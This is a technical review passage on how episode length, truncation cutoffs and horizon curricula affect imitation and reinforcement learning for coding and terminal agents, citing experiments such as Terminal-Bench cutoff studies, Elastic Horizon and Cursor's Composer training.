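Credit assignment methods treat episode length as fixed, but a developer can also change it. If reading before editing helps by improving the many decisions that follow, training on longer tasks should make the habit more worthwhile and therefore more common.

In imitation learning, training on longer episodes means keeping more of each recorded transcript, and the length kept is the supervision horizon. The model learns to copy whatever the teacher did in the extra part. A check that only confirmed an assumption counts as much as any other step, so there is no credit assignment problem. In reinforcement learning, a longer episode changes how much reward follows from the habits the agent happens to try.

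### Imitating more of each demonstration

The cleanest experiment on imitation varied only where the transcripts were cut off. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger one working in a command-line terminal. They trained four versions on the same set of completed transcripts, with a different cutoff for each: about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. Each version attempted every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal work, eight times.

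| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved in only one or two attempts | 15 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Hours of training | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Increasing the length of training episodes from 4K to 12K raised the number of successful attempts by 42%. Much of the early gain was in reliability, since the 8K version solved just one more task than the 4K version but succeeded on 19 more attempts. Beyond 12K, the number of successes stopped rising, while training took 43% longer.

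The success counts varied by only two or three between repeated evaluations, so the rise from 78 to 111 is well outside that range. But repeated evaluations don't measure how much a second training run would differ, so the fall from 29 solved tasks to 26 is less certain. Dang and colleagues describe the 16K version as more consistent because it averaged 4.23 successes per solved task, compared with 3.83 at 12K. The average rose mostly because nearly the same number of successes was divided among fewer tasks. The number of tasks solved on all eight attempts fell from six to four.

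### Early stopping, recovery and over-persistence

Agents trained with the 4K cutoff also tended to stop too early, probably because the cutoff removes the ending of every longer transcript. If 20 out of 100 demonstrations finish within 4,000 tokens, the student sees the teacher declare a task finished only in those 20, and it never sees the teacher still working past 4,000 tokens.

To study recovery, Dang and colleagues divided successes into "proactive" ones, where the failure they were looking for never appeared, and "reactive" ones, where it appeared and the agent diagnosed it and recovered. Reactive successes rose from 61 at 4K to 82 at 12K, then levelled off at 83. Proactive successes rose from 17 to 29, then slipped to 27. Most of the gain from longer demonstrations came from repairing mistakes, although avoiding them also became more common.

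These figures are better evidence about verification and recovery than about orientation. All four versions learned from the first 4,000 tokens of every transcript, where an agent would normally look around. The longer cutoffs added later events, such as failed commands, repairs and final tests. A proactive success may also be unrelated to reading first, because an agent can avoid a failure just by writing the right command.

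At 16K the agents showed signs of what Dang and colleagues call over-persistence, continuing to work when it no longer helped. Successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds of interaction at 12K and 12.7 at 16K. Among reactive successes, the average rose from 12.6 to 15.1. The two versions solved somewhat different numbers of tasks, so part of the increase may come from which tasks they solved. But the extra rounds didn't produce more successes, as they should have if they were useful checks.

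Over-persistence is a natural risk of imitation. A teacher may run a test suite three times because its first two patches failed. The student learns to run tests late in an episode but may not learn why, and then it tests a patch it has no reason to doubt.

### Why a longer demonstration can stop helping

Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off as a trade-off between two errors. The error that shrinks with length is the temporal supervision bias. They define it for a supervision horizon of $H$ decisions, out of a full length of $T$, as

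$$B(H)=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi_H^{*}}L_T(\pi)-L_T(\pi_T^{*})$$

Here $L_T(\pi)$ measures how badly policy $\pi$ imitates the teacher over the full episode. The set $\Pi_H^{*}$ contains every policy that imitates the first $H$ decisions as well as possible, and $\pi_T^{*}$ is the best policy over the full episode. Suppose two policies behave identically for ten steps, then one tests its work and the other submits immediately. They can't be distinguished by supervising only those ten steps, and $B(10)$ measures how bad the worse choice could be. The bias is zero when $H = T$.

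The error that grows with episode length comes from having a limited number of transcripts. Early in a task most transcripts look alike, but they diverge as different commands succeed or fail. If each step had three plausible results, there would be nine possible histories after two steps and about 59,000 after ten. The student gets few examples of any particular late situation, so its estimate of what the teacher would do there is poor.

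This account fits the results, but it does not predict that 12K is the best cutoff. The sum of a falling error and a rising one can be smallest in the middle or at either end. Dang and colleagues also assume that the bias never rises with length. If the account is right, the best cutoff should get longer when the developer has more transcripts, because more transcripts reduce the estimation error but not the bias.

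*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports a related problem in a different kind of agent, a policy that is given a goal to reach. Training takes a recorded run and treats one of its later states as the goal the agent had been pursuing. When the researchers chose more distant states, policies trained by imitation became worse at reaching nearby goals, while those trained by reinforcement learning declined less. Distance alone did not explain all the results, so the researchers suggest the cause is that a distant goal gives little information about which action to take now. The parallel with terminal agents is loose because they have a written task throughout.

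### Choosing which long demonstrations to use

If late situations are hard to learn because they vary so much, a developer can be choosy about them. Dang and colleagues' remedy, selective long-horizon refinement, works as follows:

1. They train the student on the opening part of every transcript.
2. They use this partly trained student to score the rest of each transcript by how probable it finds the teacher's actions.
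3. They continue training only on the continuations with the highest scores.

At 16K, this raised successful attempts from 110 to 126, and tasks solved in at least six of eight attempts from 9 to 14. Training on half of the long continuations still gave 122 successes and took 23% less time than training on all of them. On two other sets of terminal tasks, successes rose from 64 to 73 and from 137 to 155. Successes rose by about 13% to 15% in all three comparisons, so the improvement is unlikely to be an accident of one benchmark.

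The headline comparison changes two things at once, because the student learns in two stages and also skips some of the material. The scoring rule may also work against careful habits. If the teacher notices something odd and changes its whole approach, the student will probably assign that continuation a low probability, so the rule may discard it. Overall success rose, so any such loss must have been smaller than the benefit of removing confusing material, but a developer who wants to teach unusual recoveries has reason to check what the rule discarded.

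### Longer tasks with the same reasoning

In reinforcement learning, the strongest direct evidence goes against training on longer tasks. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks that had the same decision rules and required the same kind of reasoning, but differed in how many actions they took to complete. Longer tasks are usually also harder, and this design separates length from difficulty.

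Increasing episode length alone made training severely unstable. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of succeeding by chance and of assigning credit over more steps.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that two ways of reducing the effective number of steps restored stability and improved training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Macro actions let the agent bundle several moves into one decision, and subgoals divide the task into parts that the training system can check separately. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary of the work, a macro action in Sudoku might fill three cells at once, and a subgoal might be one completed 3×3 block. The summary adds that agents did better when they could choose how many moves to bundle than when the number was fixed.

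Bundling moves presumably helps by removing turns and the text that fills them, since it does not reduce the number of cells the agent could get wrong. A subgoal helps by supplying a reward that the agent can earn without finishing the puzzle, so the agent can still learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

### From short training to longer tasks

Kim and colleagues also found that agents trained with a reduced horizon performed better on tasks longer than any they had trained on. The researchers call this horizon generalisation. WisPaper describes models trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells that could still solve puzzles with 45.

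WisPaper's explanation is accuracy per step. Suppose an agent fills each cell correctly 98% of the time and cannot undo a mistake. It solves about 60% of puzzles with 25 empty cells and 40% of those with 45. Raising its accuracy to 99% lifts those figures to about 78% and 64%. Practice on the shorter puzzles improves this accuracy, so it also helps on the longer ones, where the success rate rises by more.

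Motwani and colleagues got a similar result on a different kind of work. They trained their model on chains of school mathematics problems, increasing the length in stages, and its gains carried over to harder competition problems that have no explicit chain. They report that the model improved both at solving single problems and at chaining them.

A model trained by imitation on short tasks can fail badly on longer ones. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, gave models a series of operations to perform on tables, such as sorting rows or removing columns. At each step, the model saw all the tables produced so far and two candidate operations, and had to choose the right one and write out its command. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step tasks completed all 20 four-step tests, but only 5 of 20 eight-step tests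 and none of 20 sixteen-step tests.

Models trained on examples as long as the test tasks completed 20 of 20 eight-step tasks and 17 of 20 sixteen-step tasks. Every training set contained 800 actions, so the sixteen-step model learned from 50 tasks and the four-step model from 200. Longer demonstrations therefore prepared models far better for long tasks, although they also contained more text, because later steps display more tables.

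The four-step model could perform each operation in the sixteen-step tasks but could not find the relevant table among the others on display. When Nie and colleagues restored each task to a correct intermediate state, the model's accuracy from the fifth step onwards was 50.4%, about the same as choosing between the two candidates at random. They then hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next operation. Accuracy rose to 98.3%, and the same model completed 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks.

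That may be why the two studies seem to disagree. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells whether 20 or 45 of them are empty, so the agent sees much the same thing at step 40 as at step 10. In the table tasks, every step adds material the agent has to ignore. A software project is more like the table tasks, since an agent that has read thirty files must pick out the few lines that matter for its next edit.

Hiding the irrelevant tables showed the agent which inputs mattered, so it didn't have to identify them itself. Training that always provides this help can leave an agent unable to find the relevant inputs without it. In a larger test with sixteen-step tasks, models trained on the reduced display completed all 50 tasks with that display and none of the 50 when they saw everything. The result was the same in three separate training runs.

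### Whether puzzles can settle the matter for orientation

In Sudoku and Rush Hour, the agent can see everything it needs from the start, so an action that only gathers information is worth nothing. Adding steps to such a puzzle creates more chances for error and makes credit assignment noisier, but it cannot make gathering information more valuable.

Kim and colleagues' puzzles therefore measure only one side of the trade-off. In the earlier model of a task with several stages, lengthening the task made reading first more valuable up to a point, but it also made success rarer. In a puzzle with no hidden facts, lengthening the task still makes success rarer, but there is nothing to gain from reading first. The experiments are good evidence that longer tasks make reinforcement learning harder, but they don't show whether longer tasks would make an agent read first when there is something to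 find.

An example from Cursor's internal benchmark shows what the puzzles leave out. A developer complains that a scoring job reported "failed after 3 attempts" although its second and third attempts had succeeded. The source code gives no obvious sign of the cause, and the logs contain misleading, unrelated warnings. The fault came from a build tool, which translated the code into an older form of JavaScript in a way that kept the first attempt's error in place during the later ones. An agent can find this only by comparing the code with the logs and the translated output.

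Macro actions can also be riskier when facts are hidden. An agent loses little by filling three Sudoku cells at once, but if it makes three edits to an unfamiliar project before looking at any result, a mistake in the first may undermine the other two. Bundling several searches is safer because reading one file does not usually interfere with reading another. A developer applying Kim and colleagues' remedy to a coding agent might therefore want to bundle searches more readily than edits.

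Web navigation is a partial exception among their tasks, because an agent has to open a page to see what it contains. Even so, success on web tasks does not show whether the agent gathered information before committing to a course of action. To find out, researchers would have to lengthen tasks that contain hidden facts, hold the reasoning fixed, and count the information-gathering steps.

### More room for searching

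Research on search agents comes closer, since their facts are hidden by design. *LexiHorizon* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a nine-billion-parameter agent to answer difficult questions by searching. In one comparison, the researchers cut the agent's context budget from 128,000 tokens to 64,000 and kept all other settings the same. Many attempts ran into the smaller limit, and after a while the agent's responses became much shorter and its tool use dropped sharply. With the smaller budget, 67.0% of attempts ended with a valid answer, compared with 99.9% with the full budget.

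This is the best evidence here that too tight a limit on episode length in training can teach an agent to gather less information. The likely reason is that an attempt that searches until it hits the limit never gives an answer, so it earns no reward for what it found, and training shifts towards attempts that search less. Some of the missing answers may come from searches that hit the limit, so the 33-point drop doesn't measure only what the agent had learned. The decline in tool use during training is stronger evidence that it learned to search less.

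However, the experiment changed the budget, not the tasks. It shows that an agent needs a large enough budget for its existing tasks, but not that longer tasks would teach it to search more. In coding, it supports raising a limit only when attempts regularly hit it.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that handle both images and text, found that a fixed limit of 75 turns helped little early in training, because weak agents filled the extra turns with poor actions after losing track of the task. It therefore raised the limit in stages. Keeping all the tool output in full can also do harm. It lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks in *LexiHorizon*, which normally keeps the agent's reasoning but drops some of the older output.

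### Composer and episodes longer than the context

Cursor has published the fullest account of reinforcement learning on very long coding episodes. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes tasks that require hundreds of actions, more than fit in the model's context. The model handles these tasks through self-summarisation, continuing from its own summaries, sometimes several times in one episode. Cursor introduced the technique with Composer 1.5 and used it again for Composer 2.

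Cursor reports that self-summarisation consistently led to fewer errors than a separate summary prompt and used far fewer tokens. It also reduces the number of attempts that hit the length limit, which caused the trouble with the smaller *LexiHorizon* budget.

When an agent's context is summarized, the value of early reading depends on whether the summaries keep what the agent learned. Suppose an agent learns at turn 5 that a function expects times in seconds, and needs this fact at turn 150. If each summary preserves the fact 90% of the time, it survives three summaries 73% of the time. If the fact is lost, an agent that notices can use a turn to reopen the file, but one that doesn't will guess. Because the final reward also applies to the summaries, training encourages the model to write down what it has found.

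The formula for Cursor's length penalty, which rises more slowly as an attempt goes on, is

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of the effort in the attempt, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, one more unit of effort adds 0.47 to the penalty of an attempt that has used 3 units, but only 0.10 to that of an attempt that has used 99.

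The effort $x$ includes the tokens that tools return, as well as the number of turns and tool calls. Opening a long file therefore adds to the penalty even if the agent's command is short. Cursor observed that the penalty taught the model to make several tool calls in parallel. Bundling searches this way reduces the number of turns without losing information.

Cursor believes a strong coding agent must explore and write tests, and Cassano and Rush report that better results on its internal benchmark correlate with more exploration of the codebase. This correlation has the same weaknesses as those between habits and success across agents. The benchmark is at least suitable for studying exploration, because its tasks leave the agent more to find out. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the median description is only 390 characters long.

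None of these reports compares Composer with a copy trained only on short episodes. Composer 2 also had extra pretraining on code, and Cursor gave it more of the many-turn tasks in the later stages of reinforcement learning. Cursor also added rewards for coding style and penalties for poor tool calls. Any habit of the finished model could come from one or more of these.

The extra rewards were partly a response to unwanted habits. At times during training, the model began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Reinforcement learning on long episodes therefore changes how an agent works, but it does not reliably make the agent more careful.

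### Whether the habits were already there

A rival explanation is that models learn to read and test from pretraining and demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning only makes these behaviours more frequent. Much of the programming text that models learn from describes people reading code and running tests. On this view, training on longer episodes may select for careful habits that the model already has.

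Amplification alone can produce a large change. Suppose a model reads first in 10% of its attempts, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 20% when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is 24%. If training raises the share of attempts that read first to 90%, the success rate rises to 56%, although the model has gained no new ability. *CodeMidas* reports more reading before the first edit and more checks after the last one, which is the kind of change amplification would produce.

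The usual test of this explanation measures success over repeated attempts. If reinforcement learning only shifts probability towards solutions the model could already find, the average score should rise, but the share of problems solved at least once in $K$ attempts should improve little or fall. Cursor found that both measures rose throughout the training of Composer 2, and concludes that training did more than reweight solutions the model could already find.

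That conclusion depends heavily on $K$. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Raising the rate to 10% lifts that chance to 65%, and amplification could account for the whole increase. With 500 attempts, the original model would already have a 99% chance, so amplification could add almost nothing. Only a clear gain at a large $K$ is strong evidence of something new. Motwani and colleagues report that their gains persist at high values of $K$, and they infer that the model learned new ways of reasoning. However, their tasks were mathematics problems, which didn't involve reading files or running tests.

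Performance also depends heavily on what the model can do before reinforcement learning begins. Cursor gave a smaller coding model three different amounts of extra pretraining, followed by the same imitation data and identical reinforcement learning. Versions that were better at predicting code before reinforcement learning reached higher rewards. In Nie and colleagues' table tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model with no training on such tasks completed 16 of 20 at sixteen steps, even with the full display. Both results fit the amplification explanation, but they could also arise simply because a model knows more about code or keeps better track of tables.

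The two explanations are compatible for habits that the model already shows: pretraining and demonstrations supply the habit, and the reward determines whether it becomes more common. When a habit is rare, the explanations lead to different advice. If a model reads first in 10% of its attempts, about 65% of groups of ten attempts will contain an example for training to strengthen. If the rate is 1%, fewer than 10% of groups will, and lengthening the episodes will not change that. A developer whose model rarely reads first would do better to add demonstrations of the habit before lengthening episodes.

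A direct test would count how often a model reads and tests before any reinforcement learning, then train one copy on short tasks and another on long ones with the same amount of computation. If the long-task copy read more only in situations where the original model sometimes read, amplification of existing behaviour would be enough to explain the increase.

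## In what order to train on short and long tasks

Longer tasks can make early reading more valuable, but an agent that hardly ever finishes them learns little from them. Many developers therefore start with shorter tasks and lengthen them as the agent improves, a schedule known as a horizon curriculum. The schedule can change the turn limit, the number of steps the task requires, or the point in the task where the agent takes over. Each change has a different effect on the agent's incentive to read and check.

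### What each kind of schedule changes

Suppose an agent that edits immediately finishes a task in 12 turns and succeeds 40% of the time, while one that reads first takes 20 turns and succeeds 70% of the time. Under a limit of 15 turns, reading first always fails, so training favours editing immediately by 40 percentage points. Under a limit of 30, it favours reading first by 30 points. Raising the limit to 100 doesn't change that advantage and only lets failing attempts run longer.

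Raising the turn limit can therefore reveal a benefit from reading first that the old limit hid, but it can't create one, because the task still contains the same decisions that reading could improve. If two limits both leave enough turns for a careful attempt, the lower one mainly saves computation.

Of the three changes, only lengthening the task increases the benefit of reading, because it adds decisions that depend on what the agent has read. In the earlier example of compounding errors, the gain from reading was 8 points with one stage and 47 with ten.

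When an attempt starts partway through a recorded solution, the agent has the earlier steps in its context. Less work remains, so attempts take less computation and succeed more often. The earlier steps also include any reading already done, so the agent first practises using information it did not have to find. This could break the cycle in which reading goes unrewarded because the agent can't use what it reads. Once the agent had learned to use information, its own reading would earn far more reward.

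### Raising the turn limit in stages

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, begin with a small turn limit $h_1$ and raise it at fixed intervals:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\delta$$

ScalingInter-RL raises the limit on turns during training and leaves the tasks and the reward unchanged. The researchers arrived at this method after training agents to answer questions by searching. With a limit of 10 turns, the reward rose quickly and then collapsed, which they attribute to noisy results, the difficulty of assigning credit, and overfitting to spurious behaviour. With a limit of 5, training was stable but levelled off. A rising limit eventually did better than either.

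Ten turns is very few for a coding agent, so length alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Golubev and colleagues trained on much longer attempts, but their agent had first learned from thousands of successful transcripts, a phase that Xi and colleagues skipped. A high turn limit may mainly harm an agent that has not yet learned how to use the turns.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, the rising limit beat ordinary training in the same framework on several kinds of task. The published percentages correspond to 13 of 50 web tasks with the rising limit and 11 with ordinary training, 153 and 136 of 400 search questions, 91 and 89 of 100 tasks in a crafting game, and 87 and 83 of 90 in a grid world. Most of these margins are small, but all favour the rising limit. The web comparison is also uncertain because the score for ordinary training is 22% in the results table and 16% in the text.

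Fourteen of the 17 extra correct answers on the search questions came from three sets that mostly require a single fact. On the four sets that require several linked facts, the total rose only from 66 to 69 out of 250. Persistent searching should help most on those four sets, so the schedule seems to have improved training in general more than it taught the agent to keep looking.

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) limits time instead of turns. Its agent reproduces machine-learning papers, which can take 12 hours. Training stops each attempt after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. A language-model judge then scores the code against a rubric, so an unfinished attempt can still earn part of the reward. A short limit therefore does much less damage than it would with a pass-or-fail test.

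On PaperBench, a benchmark of such tasks, KLong scored 55.9 after imitation learning, then 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages. The stage with the longest time limit brought the largest gain, but each stage also added training, and the ablation study compares each stage only with the ones before it. A run with a six-hour limit from the start might have done as well. Reinforcement learning brought only small gains on other benchmarks, raising the number of solved tasks from 304 to 314 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified and from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of hard terminal tasks.

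KLong's results can't show that the schedule taught the agent to read first, because the software around the agent forces it to read the paper and stops it from ending the task early. Imitation training had also lengthened its runs from about 115 turns to 733 before reinforcement learning began, and every training excerpt opened with the steps in which the teacher read the paper. Other developers could also force their agents to read, so that they can't learn to skip reading during a short first stage, although they could still learn to ignore what they read.

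*Long-MDR* limited its research agent to 25 turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten, and 75 for the last ten. The agent's average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five. It also seems to have learned to use a larger limit, since it scored 35.7% on a benchmark of visual web research with 50 turns and 42.3% with 75.

The comparison run with a fixed limit of 75 turns improved little and then declined. It also kept using distillation, in which a stronger model's probabilities guide the agent's choice of words, whereas the main run stopped using it after five steps. In a separate test that began with a 25-turn limit, ten steps of distillation also led to a falling score. Distillation could explain some or all of the decline under the 75-turn limit.

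The saving in computation was modest. Generating attempts took an average of 14.8 minutes per training step in the first stage and 25.3 minutes afterwards. If the first five steps had taken as long as the later ones, total generation time would have been about 9% higher.

### Letting successful attempts set the limit

A fixed schedule requires the developer to guess how many turns the tasks need. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, estimate this during training instead:

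1. They record the lengths of the latest 100 successful attempts.
2. They find the 90th percentile, the length that 90% of those attempts do not exceed.
3. They add ten turns of headroom.
4. They move the current limit a tenth of the way towards the result.

As a formula, with $K_t$ the current limit and $P_{90}$ the 90th percentile,

$$K_{t+1}=0.9\,K_t+0.1\,(P_{90}+10)$$

where the target $P_{90}+10$ must stay between 5 and 50. If the limit is 15 and the 90th percentile is 14, the target is 24 and the new limit is 15.9. The limit can also fall, which it never does in the other schedules.

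They first trained separate agents under fixed limits of 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps, the smaller model's success rate (counting the best of eight attempts) rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30. Limits between 30 and 60 gave similar results. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, results levelled off at about 20 turns. The next table gives average success rates for several ways of setting the limit, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

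| Turn limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Raised from 15 to 50 in steps | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Raised from 10 to 50 steadily | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

Starting training with a large turn limit helped on AppWorld but hurt on BFCL. Halfway through training, half of the successful AppWorld attempts took more than 14 turns and a tenth took more than 37, so a limit of 15 would have cut many of them short. On BFCL, half took more than 11 turns and a tenth took more than 24.

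Elastic Horizon had the highest score in every column, but its 2.2-point lead on AppWorld with the smaller model is no larger than the typical spread between repeated runs. Its ten-point lead with the larger model is more impressive, though it comes from a single training run. Elastic Horizon also needed 28% fewer tokens than the fixed limit of 50 to reach a 50% success rate on AppWorld. The steadily rising limit needed 47% more, so starting with a low limit does not always save computation.

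The rule has a troubling feedback loop, because successful attempts have to fit within the current limit, so the lengths that set the next limit can never exceed it. When Zhang and colleagues removed the ten turns of headroom, the limit on AppWorld shrank to about 7 turns and the success rate fell to 15%. When they replaced the 90th percentile with the median, the limit settled at about 16 turns and the success rate at 24%.

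The chosen settings avoid this collapse, but they could still keep an agent from learning to work more carefully. Suppose an agent usually skips checks and 90% of its successes take at most 20 turns. The limit then settles near 30, and a careful attempt that needs 35 turns fails however good it is. Careful attempts that do fit won't raise the limit until they make up more than a tenth of recent successes, because the rule excludes the longest tenth as probably inefficient.

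The experiments don't show whether this happened, because they measured success and length but not checking. Success on AppWorld was 12% with 5 turns of headroom, 39% with 10, 26% with 15 and 33% with 20, and nobody has explained this pattern. Zhang and colleagues call the differences between neighbouring settings comparable to the variation between repeated runs, but repeated runs varied by only 2 to 3 points. A developer who uses the rule can reduce the risk of teaching the agent a lasting habit of rushing by raising the rule's lower bound, which was 5 turns in these tests, to the length of a known careful solution.

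### Lengthening the task itself

Motwani and colleagues trained on their chained mathematics problems for 200 steps at each length, starting with single problems and ending with chains of five. Each stage continued from the previous stage's weights, and only the final answer earned a reward.

Training raised the model's accuracy from 35.1% to 58.5% on chains of two, from 6.7% to 18.8% on chains of four, and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Much of the gain on longer chains came before the model had practised on them. After training on chains of up to four, it already solved 9.2% of chains of five, and the last stage added about half a point.

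Motwani and colleagues also claim that a curriculum requires exponentially fewer samples than training at full length. An untrained model that gets each link of a chain right with probability $q$ completes all $h$ links with probability $q^h$, so it needs about $1/q^h$ attempts for one success. With $q=0.5$ and ten links, that is 1,024 attempts. If a curriculum instead adds each link only after training has made the earlier ones almost perfectly reliable, the model needs only about two attempts per success at each stage, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain.

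Their own model of the problem adds a second factor for the extra skills that long chains require:

$$s_j=p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}$$

Here $s_j$ is the probability that everything is still correct after link $j$, $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem, and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of the skills needed at that position. Early stages mainly raise $p$, and each later stage raises its own $\sigma_j$.

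The exponential saving requires each stage to make its links reliable enough for the next stage to start with a reasonable success rate. This was only partly true in the experiment. Accuracy was about 39% on chains of two after training on single problems, 15.6% on chains of four after training on chains of up to three, and 9.2% on chains of five after training on chains of up to four. If the earlier links had become reliable, these figures would have stayed level.

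By the time the model began training on chains of five, the curriculum had reduced the attempts per success from about 28 to 11. That reduction is useful, but chains this short can't show whether it grows exponentially. Motwani and colleagues wrote in the first version of the paper that the curriculum "achieves" an exponential improvement, but in the ICML abstract that it "could achieve" one.

Like Kim and colleagues' puzzles, these chains include every fact the agent needs. The experiment therefore supports lengthening tasks in stages to teach long reasoning, but it doesn't show whether an agent would learn to look for missing facts.

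### Starting near the end

In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) first have the agent take over near the end of a recorded successful attempt. Once it succeeds often enough from there, they move the starting point back by three actions, and they repeat this until it can complete most training tasks from the beginning. The required success rate was 60% for household tasks in ALFWorld and 78% for online shopping in WebShop.

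In a second, forward stage, the agent always starts from the beginning and explores more widely. Both stages split each attempt into an opening and a continuation, and give each part its own credit:

$$A^{L}(e)=\hat V(e)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e'}m(e')\,\hat V(e'),\qquad A^{R}(e,j)=R_{e,j}-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j'\neq j}R_{e,j'}$$

The first formula scores an opening by the situation $e$ it leads to. $\hat V(e)$ is the share of continuations from $e$ that succeed, and $m(e)$ is how many of the $n$ openings led to $e$. The second formula compares the result $R_{e,j}$ of continuation $j$ with the results of the other continuations from $e$, where $N$ is the total number of continuations from $e$. Du and colleagues used eight openings per task and two continuations per situation.

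Suppose four openings read the relevant file and four edit at once, and each opening has two continuations. After reading, both continuations succeed. After editing at once, one succeeds and one fails. The average success rate over the eight openings is 0.75, so reading gets +0.25 and editing at once gets −0.25. Among the continuations that follow editing at once, the successful one gets +1 and the failed one gets −1.

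This division suits orientation well because reading gets credit for leaving the agent in a better position, even if the particular continuation in the update goes wrong. The method also compares whole histories, which avoids GiGPO's problem with matching screens. However, a check that only confirms an assumption still tends to get no credit.

The full method reached 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop with a seven-billion-parameter model, 18.5 and 16.5 points above GRPO's published scores. In an ablation on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backward stage alone reached 68.8%, adding the forward stage raised this to 74.7%, and adding the split credit to both stages raised it to 80.2%. GRPO's published score for that model is 56.8%, so most of the improvement appears to come from the curriculum. However, the curriculum also uses successful recordings, which ordinary GRPO does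 not have.

For a coding agent, this order would teach orientation last, after later steps such as testing. It would depend heavily on the recordings. If the recorded agent read the code carefully, the student would start with useful information in its context and could learn to act on it, but if the recorded agent made a lucky guess, the student would practise finishing a repair without that information. The developer would also have to restore the repository and the agent's history at each starting point.

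### Whether early habits last

Agents that must learn to look before they act face a particular danger from a short first stage. It may teach them to edit at once, and the later stages then have to undo this. A simple calculation suggests when that would be difficult. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that read first and $\Delta$ the difference that reading makes to the expected reward. If nothing else about the agent changes, the average policy-gradient update moves the odds of reading first according to

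$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\eta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. When $\Delta$ changes from negative to positive, the agent retraces its path at a speed proportional to the new $\Delta$. In the example of compounding errors with a penalty of 0.10, reading had a net value of −0.02 on one-stage tasks and +0.37 on ten-stage tasks. Five or six updates on the ten-stage tasks would then undo 100 updates on the one-stage ones.

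A tight turn limit is much more dangerous. In the example that opened this section, reading first was worth −0.40 under a limit of 15 turns and +0.30 under a limit of 30. It would take about 133 updates under the higher limit to undo 100 updates under the lower one. If the one-stage tasks have neither a length penalty nor a tight limit, reading is worth +0.08 in them, so the first stage of training slightly encourages the habit that the second needs. The danger comes mainly from penalising careful steps or allowing too few turns for them.

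Recovery becomes much slower once reading is rare, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Getting back to 50% takes more than four times as many updates from 1% as from 5%. If the agent reads first in only one attempt in a thousand, a batch of 128 attempts will include such an attempt about once every eight updates, and a few unlucky failures could make reading first even rarer.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether early habits persist. Du and colleagues found that, on WebShop, the average number of different situations reached by a group of openings fell from 4.08 to 2.21 in the backward stage. It then rose to 6.68 in the forward stage and later settled at 4.92. Early narrowing did not prevent later variety, but the forward stage also used longer openings, which would reach more situations anyway.

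The *Long-MDR* agent made more tool calls as its limit rose, so it had not become fixed on short searches, though it was never likely to. Before reinforcement learning, it had imitated about 27,000 demonstrations that gathered evidence over an average of about 25 rounds, and *Long-MDR* also describes a penalty for failed attempts that used fewer than three tools. Search agents in *LexiHorizon* did learn to use their tools less under the smaller context budget, but that comparison did not test whether a larger budget would make them use their tools more again.

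None of these experiments measures how often a coding agent reads before its first edit as training moves from short tasks to long ones. A developer can at least measure this at the end of the short-task stage, and add demonstrations of reading first if it has become rare.

### Mixing all lengths from the start

Mixing short and long tasks avoids a sudden change in what training rewards. If half the tasks have one stage and half have ten, the average value of reading first is +0.175 (−0.02 for the short tasks and +0.37 for the long ones), so training encourages reading from the first updates. The agent may also learn to tell the two kinds of task apart and read only when it helps, which a schedule that never mixes them can't teach directly.

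The only direct comparison among these experiments supports training in separate stages. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a uniform mixture of chains of one to five problems, using the same total computation as the curriculum. The model did not get better at the longer chains.

This result is more surprising than it may seem. If every problem had the average success rate for its length, about half of groups of ten attempts at chains of four would have no successes, as would about 70% at chains of five. But across the whole mixture, only about 30% of groups would provide no signal because their attempts all failed or all succeeded. The true proportion may be higher, because some problems are much harder than others. The long chains may also have contributed more noise than useful credit. The comparison used one small model and simple mathematics problems with nothing to look up, so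 it is not strong evidence against mixing tasks for a coding agent.

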